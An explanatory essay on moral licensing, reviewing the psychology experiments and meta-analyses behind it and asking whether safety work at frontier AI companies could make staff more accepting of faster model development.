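# Moral licensing and safety work at companies that build risky AI

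## What is the worry, and what is moral licensing?

Moral licensing is an effect in which people who have done a good deed then behave worse, or accept worse behavior, than they otherwise would have. Social psychologists have studied it since 2001. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who spends the day volunteering and then drops litter. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which good deeds free people to engage in "behaviors that they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral". Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. Some think good deeds earn moral credit that offsets later bad behavior, while others think they serve as proof of good character. Psychologists also disagree about whether the effect is real, since many recent attempts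 to repeat the original findings have failed.

The idea has also reached the debate about artificial intelligence. The worry there is that safety work, whatever good it does, makes it easier for the people who do it to accept the rest of what their company is doing. A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models. Some of its staff do capabilities work, which makes the models more able. Others do safety work, which aims to make them less dangerous. They study how to get a model to pursue what its developers intend, test it for dangerous abilities, or monitor it in use. The two kinds of work overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers came partly out of safety research, and it also helped turn language models into products that sell.

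Suppose a safety researcher at a company that builds risky AI has spent a year building tests that show whether a model could help someone break into a power grid's computers. In March the researcher learns that training of the next model will start in April, six months ahead of plan. Everyone on the team expects the new model to be more dangerous than the present one, and the tests for it do not exist yet. The team's head asks whether anyone has concerns. The researcher says nothing and goes back to working on the tests.

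The April start is an example of acceleration, in which a company speeds up dangerous capabilities by training or releasing stronger models sooner. The word can also mean a faster pace of AI progress in general, whatever drives it. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, measured acceleration in this second sense in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses a threshold when it observes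 or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the difference. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A member of staff can object to the April start because it is a decision, whereas this faster pace is partly a fact about the technology.

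People inside these companies do have objections. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. A few speak publicly. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. So silence is one response among several, and licensing is only one possible explanation for it.

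### How experimenters look for a licence

No single case can show licensing, because nobody can see what the same researcher would have done without the year of safety work. Psychologists therefore randomly assign people to two groups, one that does something good and a neutral control that does something of no moral weight. Everyone then does the same second task, which measures the target behaviour. If the first group behaves worse than the control, the experimenters have found licensing. If it behaves better, they have found moral consistency, in which one good deed leads to another.

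*A little good is good enough* (Engel and Szech, 2020) illustrates moral licensing with an experiment run at a laboratory in Karlsruhe. Participants made a series of choices between a towel sewn under certified working conditions and an uncertified towel plus some money, from 25 cents up to 12 euros. The amount at which they switched to the money measured how much they valued decent conditions for the workers. All the towels were organic cotton for one group and conventional cotton for the other. The instructions explained that growing cotton and sewing towels are separate steps, often in different countries, so the type of cotton had no bearing on how the sewers were treated. Even so, the organic group put a lower value on the sewers' conditions. About half an hour later, the experimenters invited everyone to donate their two-euro attendance fee to refugees in a local camp, and the organic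 group gave less.

When Engel and Szech's instructions stressed that pure chance had decided who got the organic cotton, the cotton no longer worked as an excuse. This suggests that people need to feel some ownership of the good deed, as a safety researcher certainly does. Engel and Szech also paid other people to predict the choices. These people missed the effect on the towels entirely and underestimated the effect on the donations. If they are typical, common sense is a poor guide to whether licensing is happening in a given office.

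The experiment has weaknesses, though. Each group had only 50 people, and the experimenters randomly assigned whole sessions instead of individuals. The control group may also not have been fully neutral. Its members had read that conventional cotton commonly involves chemicals that pollute the soil, and some may have valued the workers' certificate more highly to make up for that. Licensing would then explain only part of the gap between the groups, and guilt in the control group would explain the rest. Other experiments can have the same problem. Engel and Szech describe an earlier one in which people who had lied for profit gave to charity more often afterwards than people who had told the truth. A gap between people who did good and people who feel guilty can therefore look like licensing even if good deeds license nothing. Across the experiments that Rotella and colleagues pooled, the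 average effect was 0.26 against a control group that had done something bad and 0.14 against a neutral one, though the difference could be due to chance.

Those figures are effect sizes, written *d* or *g* (the second is the first with a correction for small samples). An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ from one another. Suppose people rate their objection to some decision from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The neutral control averages 6.0, and the people who did a good deed first average 5.5. Then

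*d* = (6.0 − 5.5) / 2 = 0.25,

where a positive number means licensing and a negative one means consistency. An effect of 0.25 is hard to see with the naked eye. Pick one person at random from each group, and the one who did the good deed will be the milder objector about 57 times in 100, where no effect at all would give 50. Xiao and colleagues calculated that an experimenter needs 338 people, half in each group, for a 90% chance of detecting it. It follows that even a solid average effect would say very little about why one particular researcher kept quiet in one particular meeting.

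Averages from published experiments also tend to run high because of publication bias: researchers write up striking results more readily than null ones, and journals accept them more readily. Rotella and colleagues found that 88 published effects averaged 0.26, while 67 unpublished ones averaged 0.02, which is close to zero. Some of that gap might reflect weaker methods in the unpublished work. But attempts to correct for publication bias also suggest a smaller effect. Xiao and colleagues report earlier pooled estimates of between 0.18 and 0.32 before correction, and of 0.18 or −0.05 after it, depending on the method. Anyone who applies the idea to AI companies should start by assuming that the effect is small and may be zero.

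### The worry as a testable claim

In the invented case, the safety work has acted as a licence if the researcher would object more had they not done it, given the same evidence about the company. The opposite effect is also quite possible. A year spent working on dangerous abilities might make someone think of themselves as the person whose job it is to object, and they would then speak up more than a colleague without that history.

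The condition about evidence matters because safety staff see test results that others do not. If the results reassure them, they object less for a good reason, and if the results alarm them, they object more. Neither response is moral licensing. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the results are reassuring or alarming. Even METR, whose purpose was to look inside, reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. A fair comparison therefore needs people who know the same things about the company and differ only in the work they have done.

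It also needs a suitable comparison group. Capabilities staff, the obvious choice, are not a neutral control for safety staff. An engineer with a bad conscience might object to an early start in order to feel better, and one with a clear conscience might have joined precisely because they want stronger models soon. Someone who has spent the year on the payroll software would be closer to neutral if they had the same information, but they rarely will. People who choose safety work inside a frontier company also presumably had fewer objections to the company beforehand than those who turned the job down.

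### Accepting acceleration, and ceasing to question it

A researcher who "objects less" may know about the April start, have a view of it, and accept the acceleration anyway. Or they may stop questioning it, so that they no longer ask why the date moved or read what outside critics write, and could not name a finding that would change their mind.

Acceptance alone does not prove licensing, because the researcher may be right. The standard argument for staying is that if a worried researcher resigns, the company will hire someone who is probably a little less skilled and much less worried, so the tests will get worse and the model will still arrive on the same date. Staying quiet in a given meeting can also make sense if the researcher is saving their influence for the decision about release. Critics reply that the real alternative to staying is to oppose the company from outside, and that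 safety staff help the company simply by being there. Which side is right depends on the company and the person. An observer who sees only a researcher's silence cannot tell whether it comes from licensing or from a considered, possibly correct, judgement that staying does more good than harm.

Acceptance can also come from a belief about the company, with no good deed involved. Zarkesh (2026), who did research on training and then led an infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in 2026, describes this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. On this account, people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it "becomes easier to justify compromising on safety principles" to do so. Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how the company moved from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying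 near the frontier without speeding it up, to thinking it desirable to push ahead. This is one former employee's reading, but if it is correct, it would apply to a recruiter or an accountant as much as to a safety researcher, so it is a rival to the licensing explanation.

Ceasing to question is the more worrying and more informative outcome. The case for staying rests on facts that change, such as how dangerous the next model will be and how much time there is to test it. A researcher who judged in January that staying was right has a reason to reconsider in March, when the release date moves by six months. If they reconsider and still stay, they are still exercising judgement. If they don't question their decision after the news, something other than judgement may be sustaining it. Even this is weak evidence for licensing in particular, because people also stop asking when they are tired,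 when earlier questions got nowhere, or because nobody can reopen the largest decision of their working life every week.

There is more psychological evidence about acceptance than about questioning. Rotella and colleagues list the outcomes that earlier experimenters found: less cooperation, more cheating and lying, smaller gifts to charity, and a greater willingness to hire white candidates over minority ones. Engel and Szech measured a price and a donation. These are all one-time choices, and none of them shows whether a person has stopped looking for reasons to choose differently. Even if a licensing effect on such choices were well established, the second half of the worry, that people stop questioning, would need separate evidence.

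### An idea in use without a test

People in the field already use the concept. In a 2026 online discussion about pledges for staff at AI companies, one commenter suggested that employees might offset the harm of capabilities work by donating to safety causes, but also listed moral licensing among the effects to avoid. In that case, the donation is the good deed and the capabilities work is what it might excuse. For safety staff, the good deed is the job itself, which they do every day for the company whose decisions are in question. That makes it a much larger deed than a donation, and much harder to separate from the rest of working there.

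A renewed search of the literature and the web in December 2026 found no study of moral licensing among AI company staff. The closest work was *AI virtues* (2020), a theoretical paper on ethics among AI practitioners. It draws on moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards and so act against them without a bad conscience. Unlike licensing, disengagement needs no prior good deed, and the paper contains no experiment on licensing. Any claim about licensing among safety staff is therefore an inference from people choosing towels in a laboratory or answering hiring questions online. Safety staff differ from these participants because they have thought about the risks for years, and their salaries, friendships and reputations depend on what they conclude.

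## How could safety work make acceleration easier to accept?

The hiring questions come from the experiments that began the research on moral licensing, which Monin and Miller reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). They expected people who had just shown a lack of prejudice to feel freer to voice an opinion that others might take for prejudice than people who had not had the chance to show this. The competing explanations of why this might happen lead to different expectations about a safety researcher.

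### The original experiments

In Study 1, an experimenter approached 202 Princeton undergraduates with an anonymous survey. Sixty of them marked five statements about "most women" as right or wrong, including that most women are not really smart and that most women need a man to protect them. Another 59 judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. The "most" group rejected 4.15 of the five on average, compared with 2.49 for the "some" group, so the "most" group had a better opportunity to show that they were not sexist. A further 81 students read no statements and served as a control.

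All the students then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites, bargain with foremen and impress clients with technical knowledge. Monin and Miller asked them whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant that sex made no difference and higher numbers meant a preference for a man. The "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3 and the control group 4.5. The difference came from the men, who averaged 5.1, 4.4 and 4.6 in the same order. The women averaged between 4.3 and 4.4 in every group, perhaps because the blunter statements had insulted them. Xiao and colleagues put the gap between the "most" and "some" groups at 0.87 standard deviations for men and 0.10 for women.

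Reading sexist statements might by itself make people more sexist. To check this, Monin and Miller had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without judging them right or wrong. The wording made no difference to these men's answers about the cement job, so the licence seemed to come from rejecting the statements.

Study 2 replaced the statements with a hiring choice. Each of 132 students picked one of five applicants for an entry-level job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with the highest grades, an economics degree and a prestigious college. The best applicant was a white woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a white man for the control group. The other four were always white men. Half of the students then answered the cement question. The other half imagined being the police chief of a small rural town, where officers told racist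 jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year because of the hostility. They rated whether a new job there suited a Black or a white officer better. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the Black man averaged 4.8, and the control group averaged 4.4. This time men and women responded alike.

The act that served as a licence in Study 2 was tiny. Anyone who wanted to hire well would have picked the star applicant, so the choice was almost no evidence about their prejudice. Monin and Miller compared it to companies that advertise their few minority employees as proof of fairness. If so little can work as a licence, a year of building safety tests might seem more than enough, but the evidence that such small acts work has since weakened. A later repeat of Study 1 found a much smaller effect, and Xiao and colleagues found no consistent effect when they repeated Study 2.

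The second choice was also not clearly wrong. A student might sincerely believe that a Black officer would be miserable in that police force. Monin and Miller thought that credentials only make people less afraid to say such things, without making them want to say them more. If so, their experiments may show people becoming franker instead of worse. Similarly, a safety researcher might have privately thought all along that an early start to training was defensible. After a year of safety work they might say so more readily, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the work had changed their mind.

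### What the good deed leaves behind

The oldest explanation is moral credits. In *Moral Self-Licensing* (2010), Merritt, Effron and Monin compare it to a bank account, where good deeds are deposits, wrongs are withdrawals, and the balance can run out. The later act still looks wrong to the person who does it. Xiao and colleagues compare this to buying carbon offsets, which doesn't reduce the harm the buyer does to the environment. Moral credits don't require an audience, since people can keep track of their own.

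If moral credits explain why the invented researcher goes along with the April start, the researcher thinks starting early is a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but feels they have done their part and can let it go. Keeping quiet uses up some of their credit, so they should feel a little worse about themselves afterwards and find it harder to keep quiet the next time. However, a participant in an experiment does one good deed and then uses up the credit, whereas the researcher goes back to the tests the next morning. If that work keeps adding credit, a safety researcher might never visibly run out while the job lasts.

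With moral credentials, by contrast, the good deed is evidence about what kind of person one is, and that evidence changes how a later act looks. A manager with a record of fair hiring can turn down a minority applicant and feel sure that prejudice had nothing to do with it. The evidence is not used up, so it can cover any number of later acts, provided that each has an innocent interpretation. Nobody else has to know about the good deed, either. Monin and Miller tested this in Study 3, in which 30 students did the hiring task and then the police question. Some of those who had been able to pick a Black star applicant got the police question from a second experimenter, who seemed to know nothing of the first task. They averaged 4.8, against 4.9 for those who dealt with one experimenter throughout and 4.2 for the control group. With about ten students in each group, though, this is weak evidence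 that credentials work when nobody else knows of the good deed.

A researcher with credentials would see the April start itself differently. They might think, "I take these dangers more seriously than almost anyone, so if I am not alarmed, there is probably no cause for alarm." They would also see their own silence as patience rather than cowardice. Someone relying on credits accepts acceleration while knowing that something is wrong, and may question it later. Someone with credentials has no reason to question it again, because they think the matter is settled. So if safety work does stop people from asking questions, it more likely does so through credentials, although Monin and Miller did not measure whether anyone stopped asking.

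On the reputation account, a good deed gives someone licence because other people think well of them for it. Rotella and colleagues argue that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so a person who has one can behave slightly worse without losing it. They need not be calculating, or even aware of it. A good reputation survives small lapses, but a serious lapse, or one that looks hypocritical, can destroy it. The later act may or may not seem wrong to the person doing it, since what matters is how it looks to others. The effect requires the same audience for both acts, because a new observer would not know about the good deed.

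Everyone in the meeting about the April start knows who built the tests, so the researcher can stay silent without seeming indifferent to danger. But reputation could also push the researcher to speak. Colleagues may expect a safety researcher to object, in which case silence would hurt the researcher's reputation more than that of an engineer who maintains the payroll software. In the laboratory, people meet strangers who expect nothing in particular of them, so the experiments provide little evidence about which of these pressures would be stronger in a company.

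The three accounts can overlap. The reputation account is about who has to be convinced by the good deed, while credits and credentials are about how the deed excuses later behavior. A researcher's colleagues might think that the researcher has earned some slack, or that someone with that record must have good reasons. Rotella and colleagues say they cannot tell these apart from their own results, and Merritt and colleagues think credits and credentials are both real and operate in different situations. Still, the accounts lead to different predictions about the same person. The table compares the researcher with a colleague who knows the same facts but has no record of safety work, and all of its predictions are inferences.

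| Situation | If credits are at work | If credentials are at work | If reputation is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher rates the April start in an anonymous survey | Rates it as wrong as the colleague does | Rates it less wrong than the colleague does | Rates it as wrong as the colleague does |
| The company brings forward another model in September | Objects more than in April, unless new safety work has restored the balance | Stays as quiet as in April, if the decision still has an innocent interpretation | Stays quiet until others begin to doubt their commitment |
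| A new head of research, who does not know the researcher's work, asks for concerns in private | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Objects as readily as the colleague |
| The company hides a failed safety test from a regulator | May stay quiet, if the balance is large enough | Objects, perhaps more strongly than the colleague | Objects, because silence would look hypocritical |

### Why acceleration might suit credentials

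Monin and Miller suggested that a good deed can serve as a credential for a later act only if that act is ambiguous enough for the good deed to change how it looks. They contrasted this with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request, such as a short telephone survey, become more likely to agree to a large one. Agreeing to the first commits them to the second, because refusing would make them look like fair-weather helpers. Monin and Miller expected that a plainly sexist second question would have made their own participants more careful instead.

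The April start is ambiguous, like the police question. The company may be starting early to beat a competitor to market. It may also believe that a careful company should stay in front, or want its safety team to study the stronger model sooner. Several of these could be true at once. The April start also has an uncertainty that the hiring questions lack, because nobody knows whether the next model will do serious harm. A researcher with a record of taking danger seriously could honestly settle on the kinder interpretation.

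Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about an executive who had promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. Some also learned that the executive had a good moral record. When the record concerned race and the executive said he had decided on competence, readers condemned the decision less because they were less likely to see it as discrimination, which fits the moral credentials account. When the record was in another area, they excused him but still saw the decision as wrong, which fits the moral credits account. The record did not help an executive who had fought for minority recruitment but now said that Black people make poor managers, because he looked like a hypocrite.

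Safety work and acceleration both concern danger from AI, so they fall in the same area. By analogy with the experiment, a safety record would excuse silence about a debatable training date but make silence about an obvious wrong look worse. However, the experiment was about how people judge others, and they may judge themselves differently. How ambiguous an early start is also depends on what the company has said. If it had promised in writing not to train a new model until the tests for it were ready, the April start would break that promise and be harder to interpret kindly.

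There is little evidence, however, that ambiguity matters. In 2010, Merritt and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether people license their own ambiguous acts more readily than their blatant ones. Rotella and colleagues later found no difference in licensing between the two across the experiments they pooled.

### Credit for wrongs not done

Safety researchers can also take comfort in not having taken a capabilities job. Many have the skills for one, and some have turned down offers, so they can truthfully say that they could have worked on capabilities. Choosing not to may feel like a good deed in itself.

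*Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments on this kind of thought. In three of them, some white participants could look back on a task in which they had passed up chances to act in a racist way. Compared with others, they felt that they had given more evidence of their virtue, expressed less racial sensitivity, and were more likely to favour white people over Black people in questions about jobs and money. In the other three, the experimenters threatened some participants' sense of themselves as people who were not racist. Those participants then remembered an earlier task as having offered more racist options than others did. They overestimated how many Black people they had encountered in it, and recalled particular individuals as looking more stereotypically Black than they really did.

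If the same thing happens to safety staff, a researcher who feels uneasy about the April start might come to remember a vague conversation with a capabilities team as a firm offer they turned down, or the work as more reckless than it was. But people agree more readily that a racist choice is wrong than that capabilities work is, and many safety researchers work beside capabilities staff they respect. A researcher who sees nothing wrong with capabilities work gets no moral credit for turning it down.

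The effect may also depend on what people already want. *The immoral road not taken*, a Stanford dissertation, found that avoiding a racist alternative shifted hiring preferences towards white applicants only among participants with relatively prejudiced attitudes. This fits Monin and Miller's view that a licence removes a restraint rather than creating a wish. On that view, a licence would have no effect on a safety researcher who does not want the next model to arrive early, but many do have some such wish. They may own shares in the company, be curious about the stronger model, or want to avoid a quarrel with colleagues they like.

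### Credit for good deeds still planned

Even a good deed that people have not yet done might license them to behave worse. *Prospective moral licensing* (2015), by the psychologists Jessica Cascio and E. Ashby Plant, reports four studies in which people who expected to do something good, such as give blood or take part in a fundraiser, showed more racial bias than a control group. Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of the studies, with 94 undergraduates, none of them Black. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would donate blood if there were a drive in the next few weeks, and 25 said yes. Another 29 answered a question with no moral content, and 27 were asked nothing. All of them then rated how much they agreed with openly racist statements, for example that Black people are generally less intelligent than white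 people. The 25 who had agreed to give blood expressed more prejudice than either of the other groups.

Such statements are hard to interpret innocently, so Cascio and Plant concluded that the planned donation had worked as a credit, not a credential. If they are right, credits can license blatant wrongs as well as debatable ones, and a safety record might excuse more than it would if it worked only as a credential.

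The experiment has two weaknesses. The three groups add up to 81 people, and the other 13 were presumably those who declined to give blood. If so, the experimenters compared willing donors with an unselected group, and the comparison was no longer fully random. There is no obvious reason willing donors would be more prejudiced than other people, so this may not explain the result. The small numbers are a bigger problem. With groups of this size, a difference has to be at least about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have detected a small true effect only if chance exaggerated it.

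Merritt and colleagues describe a milder version of the same pattern. In experiments by the marketing researchers Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar, people were more likely to choose a chocolate-chip cookie over a low-fat yoghurt if they expected to make the same choice again a week later. Expecting a second choice made them feel less guilty about the first, presumably because they planned to choose the yoghurt next time.

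Safety work offers many chances to put off acting until later. A researcher who keeps quiet in March may intend to object when the company decides whether to release the model, or to finish the missing tests before training ends. Such a plan can be sound, but it becomes suspect if it excuses the silence and the researcher, when the release comes, puts off speaking up until the next model. Before the release, an outside observer can't tell the two cases apart.

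### Inflating one's credentials under threat

People may value their past good deeds more when they need the moral credit. Effron (2014), in *Making mountains of morality from molehills of virtue*, reported seven studies. In the first several, white participants who worried that their next action could seem racist overestimated how much an earlier decision would convince an observer that they were not prejudiced. They needed some evidence to build on, but weak evidence had the same effect as strong evidence. The overestimate also backfired, since observers thought these participants more prejudiced. Effron found a similar pattern in studies of charitable giving, driven by people who especially valued being moral.

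If the same thing happens at an AI company, the news of the April start would be part of the mechanism, because it threatens the researcher's picture of themselves as someone who keeps AI safe. The researcher could then start to see the year of tests as a larger contribution than they did in February, although nothing about the tests has changed. Safety staff may be more prone to this than most people, because many of them chose the work for moral reasons. Even weak tests could have this effect, since people under threat do not seem to look closely at how strong their evidence is. If observers outside the company respond as Effron's did, they would think worse of a researcher who cites the tests to defend the company than of one who does not mention the tests.

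People may also collect moral credentials before they need them. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that participants who expected to turn down a Black job candidate, or to take a test that might reveal racial bias, first tried to show that they were not racist. A company's staff could similarly start a safety project because they already intend to go along with an early training run. An observer who noticed that people with safety projects object less could not tell whether the projects caused their acceptance or resulted from it.

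### Which of these ideas have others retested?

Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, treated planning a good deed or refraining from a wrong as enough to license worse conduct, but these ideas have less independent support than that suggests. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran 22 licensing studies drawn at random from the literature. Their listed ways of inducing a licence include hiring a Black candidate, buying a green product and recalling a time when one helped others. None involves a planned good deed, a wrong that someone could have done but did not, or a threat to people's moral identity. The omission may be due to chance, but it means the evidence for those ideas still comes largely from the original experiments.

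The closest thing to a retest of the effect of wrongs not done comes from the same three psychologists. In *The unhealthy road not taken*, Effron, Monin and Miller (2013) found that dieters expressed weaker intentions to pursue their weight-loss goals than other dieters did if they had thought about unhealthy things they could have done but didn't. The study extends the idea to self-control but does not repeat the original experiments.

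The evidence that planned good deeds can license bad behaviour is somewhat broader. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cojoc and Stoian in which people who expected to give to charity cheated more beforehand. Rotella and colleagues pooled five effects from experiments in which people stated an intention to do good. The average effect was 0.53, the largest for any method of inducing a licence that they compared. But the five effects came from only 553 people, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.92, and the estimate isn't corrected for publication bias.

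## How well has moral licensing replicated?

An average from 553 people is easy to doubt. The averages that made moral licensing look established drew on thousands of people, but most of the experiments behind them were also small. When researchers repeated some of them with larger groups, they usually found a much weaker effect or none.

### The first pooled estimates

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, pooled 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants in total, between a control group and people who had done, recalled or planned something good. The average effect size was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true averages that fit the data) of 0.23 to 0.38. They put the typical effect in social psychology at 0.43, so licensing looked real but slightly weaker than the typical effect.

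The results varied more than chance would explain, so the team checked whether it mattered if people had recalled a good deed or a good trait, if the later behavior was real or hypothetical, if both acts belonged to the same area of life, and if the control group was neutral or had done something bad. None of these made a reliable difference, but publication did. The 57 comparisons from published articles averaged 0.43, while the 34 unpublished ones averaged 0.11.

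The larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects. The four largest comparisons in the data had between 278 and 567 participants, and their effects were 0.00, −0.05, −0.15 and 0.23, which average about zero. The largest effect, 1.26, came from 54 students in Cascio and Plant's experiment on giving blood. Adding participants does not make a true effect smaller, so many of the small experiments were probably published because chance had made their results large.

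Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, pooled 106 effects and got an average of 0.32. They calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make this average statistically insignificant, and concluded that publication bias was not a serious problem. That calculation assumes that the unpublished results average zero. If there were no true effect and journals favored positive results, the unpublished ones would average below zero, and far fewer would cancel out the published ones.

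### Two corrections that disagree

Kuper and Bott (2019) made that criticism in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and reanalyzed the same data after fixing some errors. The worst concerned a 2010 experiment by Mazar and Zhong, in which people who had bought green products in a simulated shop later stole more money. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered its effect twice, and both values were above 3 when the true figure was 0.53. The values were too large because Mazar and Zhong had mislabelled their standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. With about 40 people per group, dividing by the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes an effect look about six times too large.

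Kuper and Bott also merged results that came from the same participants and removed experiments that did not test licensing in the usual sense. Four of the removed experiments involved other people's good deeds, so Kuper and Bott's estimates have no direct bearing on whether working for an admired employer gives people a licence. The remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27 before Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias, which they did in two ways.

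One method, PET-PEESE, uses the link between the size of an experiment and its result. The standard error of an effect measures how far chance can easily push it, and for *N* people in two equal groups it is about 2/√*N*. If researchers published everything, small experiments would scatter widely but evenly around the true effect. If they publish mainly significant results, the small experiments that reach print are the ones with large effects, because a small experiment cannot reach significance any other way. Effects then rise with the standard error. Kuper and Bott fitted a straight line to this relationship:

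effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

An experiment with 81 people has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25. With 567 people, the standard error is 0.08 and the predicted effect is 0.06. The corrected estimate is the value of the line at a standard error of zero, as in an infinitely large experiment. This value is −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. Because it was not clearly different from zero, they kept the straight line instead of doing a second fit with the squared standard error, which is more accurate when there is a real effect.

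The other method, a three-parameter selection model, relies on statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if its *p*-value, the chance of getting a result at least that large with no true effect, is below 0.05. The model estimates the average true effect, how much true effects vary between experiments, and how much less often nonsignificant results get into the data than significant ones. If they get in a quarter as often, each nonsignificant result in the data stands for about four that researchers obtained, and the model gives it correspondingly more weight. This method gave a corrected average of 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

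Some of the gap between −0.05 and 0.18 may be chance, since both intervals include the values from 0.06 to 0.16. But each method also has its own weaknesses. PET-PEESE treats any tendency for smaller experiments to find larger effects as a sign of bias, but that tendency can have other causes. For example, researchers who know in advance which versions of an effect are strong will run small experiments on those and large experiments on the weak ones. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened with licensing, because nobody has worked out what makes the effect strong or weak. Several of the large experiments also closely repeated small ones and found much smaller effects. Still, PET-PEESE can overcorrect, especially if experimenters have tried several analyses and reported the most favorable.

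The selection model's estimate depends on the *p*-value below which a result is assumed to be publishable. Kuper and Bott set this cutoff at 0.05, but some licensing researchers had treated *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as support for their hypothesis. When Kuper and Bott used cutoffs between 0.10 and 0.30, the corrected average effect fell to about 0.05 or less. They had not planned this analysis, so they treat the result as tentative. The model can also overestimate the effect when experiments measure several outcomes. Kuper and Bott had to average these outcomes, but the experimenters may have published because of one striking result. In simulations, this made the model's estimates too high, by more than 0.10 in the most extreme case.

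Nearly all of the disagreement between the two methods concerns the North American experiments, where their estimates were −0.13 and 0.31 and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For the European experiments, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.11. Kuper and Bott could not say for certain that the true average is zero, but they thought it was very small and suspected that even 0.18 was too high.

### How many people does a fair test need?

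To judge the replications, it helps to know how many participants an experiment needs. A useful rule is that each of the two groups should have about

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the true effect. The 16 comes from two customary standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *n* people in each group, the gap between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For four out of five experiments to pass that mark, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives 15.7 / *d*².

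Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The 91 comparisons in the 2015 analysis had about 81 people each on average, or 41 per group. The table shows how an experiment of that size would do. Its last row uses the result of Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments.

| True effect | Where the figure comes from | People needed per group | Chance that 41 per group detects it |
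|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Men in Monin and Miller's first study | 21 | 97% |
| 0.43 | Average of the published comparisons, 2015 | 87 | 49% |
| 0.31 | Average of all 91 comparisons, 2015 | 166 | 28% |
| 0.18 | Average after the selection model's correction | 494 | 13% |
| 0.15 | Many Labs 3 | 711 | 10% |

Blanken and colleagues did the same calculation for their own estimate. They recommended 165 people per group and estimated that existing studies had, on average, a 28% chance of detecting the effect. So even if licensing were as strong as they estimated, about seven in ten experiments should have failed to detect it.

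With only 41 people in each group, an effect also has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The published comparisons averaged 0.43, which is so close to this minimum that the average may reflect the need for significant results more than the true effect.

By the same arithmetic, a study of AI company staff would need about 1,400 people, half with a record of safety work and half without, to detect an effect of 0.15 from safety work on objections to acceleration. A single company's safety team would probably be too small.

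### Repeating the best-known experiments

In 2009, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote a story about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous" gave less to charity than people who used neutral words. In a similar experiment, participants imagined managing a factory, and those who had written positive stories chose to run costly filters for toxic gases less often. The effect sizes were 0.62 and 0.59, but each group had only 14 to 17 people, and both confidence intervals included zero.

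Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Meijers repeated these experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014). They used the original materials and tested 105 Dutch students on donations, 150 more on the filters, and 940 Americans online on both. People who had written positively about themselves did not behave worse than the neutral control group in any of the three studies. When the team pooled their results with those of the two original experiments, the average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

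In the online experiment, people who had written about themselves with negative words, such as "greedy", offered more to charity than people who had used positive or neutral words. Without the neutral control, an experimenter might have called the difference between the negative and positive groups licensing.

One weakness of these replications is that 44% to 56% of participants did not follow the instructions. Some wrote about another person, and others used the words to say what they were not. The result was the same when the team looked only at people who had written about themselves as asked, though this left smaller groups. The team concluded only that the writing task was unlikely to produce licensing, which does not rule out licensing in general.

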